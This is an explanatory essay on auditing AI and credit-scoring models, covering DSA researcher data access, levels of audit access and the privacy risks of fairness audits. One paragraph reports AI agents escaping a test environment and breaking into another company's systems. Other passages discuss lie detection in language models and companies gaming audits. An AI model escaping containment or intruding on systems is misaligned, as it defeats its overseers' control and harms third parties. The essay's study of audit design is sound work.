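A private auditor works for the bank, so the bank could influence the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, says that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Dana might find a certificate on the bank's website saying the model passed an audit, but that wouldn't explain her own refusal.

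### Researchers inside the platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers study private data held by very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks" such as illegal content or harm to elections. The DSA's rules for letting outsiders work with confidential data are unusually detailed and could serve as a model for sectors it does not cover, such as banking.

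*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the rules. Researchers apply through an online portal. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, declare that they have no commercial interest in the project, disclose their funding, explain why they need these particular data and describe how they will protect them. The regulator in the country where the platform is established normally has 80 working days to decide. If it agrees, it sends the platform a formal request with the dates and conditions of access.

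Under the DSA, the regulator, not the platform, sets the conditions for researchers' access. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would create a significant vulnerability. Commercial concerns can justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal. Trade secrecy affects only how researchers get the data, whereas D&B wanted it to settle whether CK got more information.

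For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers analyse the data without taking a copy. Its operator must give each researcher a personal login, show them only the approved data, log their access and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform may not restrict researchers' choice of standard analysis tools unless the regulator's request includes that restriction. Researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge, and the regulator publishes a summary of each request with its access conditions.

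Researchers have found it hard to get access. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 on five of seven counts. Among other things, it found that they had not proved they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of its official languages, and had not explained well enough what they would publish, given the personal data involved. They accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure, not a grant proposal. They add that most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most of the work falls on one national regulator with limited resources.

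By 19 May 2026 the national regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). As of mid-September they had not approved any, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), a report on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. The secure environments therefore remain largely untested for this purpose. The scheme will soon apply to an AI company, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

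### How much an examiner needs to see

Companies and auditors disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels. At Dana's bank they would look like this:

- With black-box access, the examiner sends in applications and sees the scores.
- With grey-box access, the examiner also sees some of the numbers inside the model.
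- With white-box access, the examiner sees everything inside the model, including the weights, and can retrain it.
- With outside-the-box access, the examiner gets the material around the model, such as the training data, the code and the bank's internal tests.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is too weak for a rigorous audit. No examiner can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible applications, so rare failures stay hidden. A company that knows the tests can correct the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Google took nearly the opposite view when it lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

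*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the system itself, works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is consistent with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access when the stakes are high.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors gain from more access. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each one's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it saw.

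In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups. Across 1,650 small models, more queries and a larger auditor improved the estimate more than access to the model's internals did. Access to the internals was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect whether a company had reported the model's real answer or swapped in its answer to a different input. When the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models, seeing one layer of internal numbers was crucial, and further layers added little.

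The tests were artificial. The models in the group comparison had only five inputs, and a better audit method might do more with less access. Still, the tests suggest that Dana's bank could have its model tested for bias without handing over the weights, provided it allowed enough queries. An examiner who suspected the bank of faking the answers would need to inspect the model itself.

Neither kind of access to the model would reveal Dana's problem, because the model did what the bank built it to do. The mistake is in her file, so her examiner needs the records the bank took the 14-month figure from. The most heated part of the dispute, over access to model weights, has little bearing on her case.

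### Opening the model without losing it

Companies have reasonable worries about deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists leaks of intellectual property, misuse of the model by evaluators and the staff time needed for safeguards. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

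Casper and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use or that researchers have proposed. The company could let auditors run their own analyses remotely without letting them copy the weights, or it could give them a mock model and mock data. At Dana's bank, the examiner would write and debug a test on invented borrowers, and the bank would run the finished test on the real ones. The bank could cheat at that step unless the test ran in an enclave. With remote access, some internal numbers, such as weights multiplied by activations, may let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Someone independent would have to rule on requests that the company thinks go too far.

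Auditors could also work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, employing more than 300 from about 80 countries. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would punish leaks. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is a good reply to the worry about know-how, but auditors would add to the risk companies already face from departing employees.

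Safeguards can also limit what an examiner finds out, as an investigation in 2026 shows. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Working on site protected OpenAI's secrets. The other limits mostly restricted what the public could learn, and a regulator might not have accepted all of them if it had set the terms, as under the DSA.

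### What the audit report gives away

An examiner can keep every file secret and still expose people through the published results. Suppose a regulator reports a bank's approval rates by age and town, and one line reads "over 80, three applicants, none approved". Anyone who knows that a neighbour over 80 applied can tell that the bank refused her. Running totals can also reveal individual decisions. If a report shows 7 approvals out of 12 applicants for a group in March and 7 out of 13 in April, the bank refused the thirteenth applicant.

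In a common arrangement inside companies, the team that builds a model isn't allowed to see applicants' race or sex, so it asks a compliance team that can see them how fair each version is. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) shows that a single answer can reveal one person's group. If a version of the model approves only one applicant, Petra, the group with an approval rate above zero must be hers. The usual remedies are to refuse such questions, set a minimum group size or add noise to the published figures.

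A minimum group size can also leave the smallest groups without any check. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule makes statistical sense because small samples give unreliable rates.

Even a reassuring result, such as a finding that a model is fair, can help an outsider infer confidential data. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022), the attacker tries to learn a sensitive detail, such as sex, about everyone in the training data. The attacker knows these people's other details and the model's decision about each of them, and has a separate set of similar people whose sex is known. The attacker trains a second model on that set to predict each person's sex and how certain each prediction is, then uses the fairness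 result to correct the predictions.

Suppose the bank approved 40 of 100 people. The attacker guesses that 50 of the 100 are women, 14 of whom were approved, and 50 are men, 26 of whom were approved. The approval rates would then be 28% for women and 52% for men. But according to the audit report, both rates are within two points of the overall 40%, so some guesses must be wrong. The smallest correction that fits the report changes nine guesses, for example by relabelling nine approved "men" as women. The rates become 39% for women (23 of 59) and 41% for men (17 of 41). The attacker changes the least certain guesses first, since these are the most likely to be wrong.

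Ferry and colleagues write the problem as

minimise Σ pᵢ · |sᵢ* − ŝᵢ|, subject to |approval rate of each group − overall rate| ≤ ε

where ŝᵢ is the original guess about person i, sᵢ* the corrected one, pᵢ the attacker's confidence and ε the gap that the report allows. They tested this on three tables of US census data with between 45,000 and 136,000 people, two ways of training fair models and four definitions of fairness. The correction improved the reconstruction significantly, and it still worked well when nobody had published the fairness result, because the attacker could estimate it.

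Keeping the audit report secret would not stop the attack, because a law that requires every lender to stay within a certain gap gives outsiders the same information. But the attacker needs to know almost everything else about the people in the data, so the risk comes more from a business partner than from a stranger.

### Correcting a bias can expose people

If an audit finds that a model treats groups unequally, the regulator may order the company to retrain it with a fairness constraint. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested how this affects the privacy of people in the training data. Their constraint requires the model to make errors equally often for both groups among people with the same true outcome. They trained decision trees with and without it, then ran a membership attack that flags a record as training data when the model's error on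 it is below a cut-off, which differs for each subgroup.

The table shows how often the attack was right, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one dataset, the model predicts which law students pass the bar exam, and in the other, which bank customers accept an offer. The paper only numbers its subgroups, so the descriptions here are inferred from their sizes.

| Subgroup | Share of the data | Ordinary model | Fair model |
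|---|---|---|---|
| White students who failed | 2.7% | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| Non-white students who failed | 2.3% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| White students who passed | 81.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| Customers under 25 who accepted | 0.7% | 64.5% | 70.7% |

The small subgroups were already the most exposed, and the constraint mostly increased their exposure. It can force a model to do better on people who are hard to predict, and with few examples the easiest way to do that is to memorise them. For the white students who failed, accuracy rose from 43% to 54% on the training data, but only from 11% to 12% on new students.

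Chang and Shokri conclude that the privacy loss falls on the unprivileged subgroups, which fairness is supposed to help. By "unprivileged" they mean the subgroup for which the ordinary model is least accurate. In the law school data, that seems to be white students who failed, so the largest privacy loss did not fall on the racial minority. The minority also gained little from the fairness constraint. For non-white students who failed, accuracy on new cases dropped from 29% to 23%.

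Deep trees leaked far more than shallow ones. For white students who failed, the attack on the fair model was right 58% of the time with trees five levels deep and 96% with trees fifteen levels deep. These are upper estimates, because the researchers chose each cut-off knowing who was in the training data. The fairness constraint did not always raise the risk. In one test on criminal defendants, the risk fell slightly for one subgroup. Another way to make a model fair is to adjust its decisions after training. This lowered the risk on artificial data, but it did so by making the model worse for others, cutting accuracy for one subgroup from 85% to 48%.

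Later work supports part of this. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that minority subgroups leaked more on every dataset tested, but some fairness methods lowered the risk for particular subgroups while others shifted it. One method that lowered it, "egr", appears to belong to the same family as the one Chang and Shokri used, so the method alone does not determine the outcome. A regulator that orders a bank to fix a bias should have someone repeat the membership test for each subgroup afterwards.

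### How Airbnb measures bias without storing each guest's race

To check whether a company treats ethnic groups differently, an examiner needs to know who belongs to which group. Many companies do not hold this information, and many customers would not want them to. In 2020, the home-rental company Airbnb published a method for dealing with this problem, when it wanted to know whether hosts in the United States turned down Black guests more often than white ones.

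The method splits the sensitive information between Airbnb and an outside partner with a duty of confidentiality. Airbnb sends the partner guests' first names and profile photos, each with a temporary code, but no booking records. The partner judges what race a host would probably perceive each guest to be and sends back the codes with these labels. Airbnb uses k-anonymity to make its booking records less specific, so that each one matches several guests, and then attaches the labels to these records.

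Suppose five guests each have three accepted requests and one rejected request. Airbnb learns that the partner labelled three of the five as white, one as Black and one as Asian, but not which guest has which label. As with Fiona's salary, the protection would fail if all five had the same label, so the method requires at least two different labels in each group and changes some labels where necessary.

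Airbnb later reported that in 2021 guests perceived as white succeeded in booking 94.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. Each percentage covers so many guests that it reveals nothing about any individual guest.

The protection depends on Airbnb and its partner keeping their data separate. If they pooled the photos, codes and original records, they could label every guest by race. The labels record the race a guest appears to be in a photo, which suits a study of hosts who see the photo but not a study of a bank's scoring model. A bank would do better to have a third party ask customers their race. The result helps guests as a group, but it would not help one guest show that a particular host rejected her because of her race.

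### Accepting a conclusion without seeing the reasons

Dana's examiner depends on the bank for the model, the files and often the fee, so a bank that wanted to cheat could show a cleaner model than the one it uses. To make this harder, a regulator could appoint the examiner and charge all banks a levy to pay for the work. The examiner, rather than the bank, could pick the cases, compare the model's scores with those in letters that customers have already received, and check the model against a commitment that the bank published earlier. Cheating would still be possible, but whatever the bank showed the examiner would have to agree with thousands of letters that it can't take back.

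Expertise is a harder problem. If 49 applications kept the DSA's regulators busy for months, a data protection authority could not examine every refused loan. It could check a random sample of refusals and any that applicants dispute. Many disputes don't need a specialist. Someone who can read a credit file could find Dana's missing account, and rerunning the model with the right figure takes seconds. Specialists could then focus on questions such as whether equally good models disagree about her.

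The most serious objection is that Dana has to accept a conclusion without seeing the reasons. If the examiner writes "We found no error", she cannot tell a careful examination from a careless one. The examiner can partly address this by listing every value the bank used about her, describing each check, and saying what the report leaves out and why. Only the model's inner workings and other people's files would then have to stay secret from her, and a court could let her lawyer see some of that in confidence.

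Dana should also be able to ask the examiner questions. Asking "Did you search under my former name?" reveals nothing about the model, and it could have settled her case in an afternoon. But if the examiner reports that twenty equally good models would all refuse her, she can't check that, and her best option may be a second examiner.

A duty of secrecy can also limit what an examiner can do about a mistake. An auditor working under contract who finds the mistake in Dana's file may be free to tell only the bank. A data protection authority must also keep the bank's secrets, but it can order the bank to correct her record.
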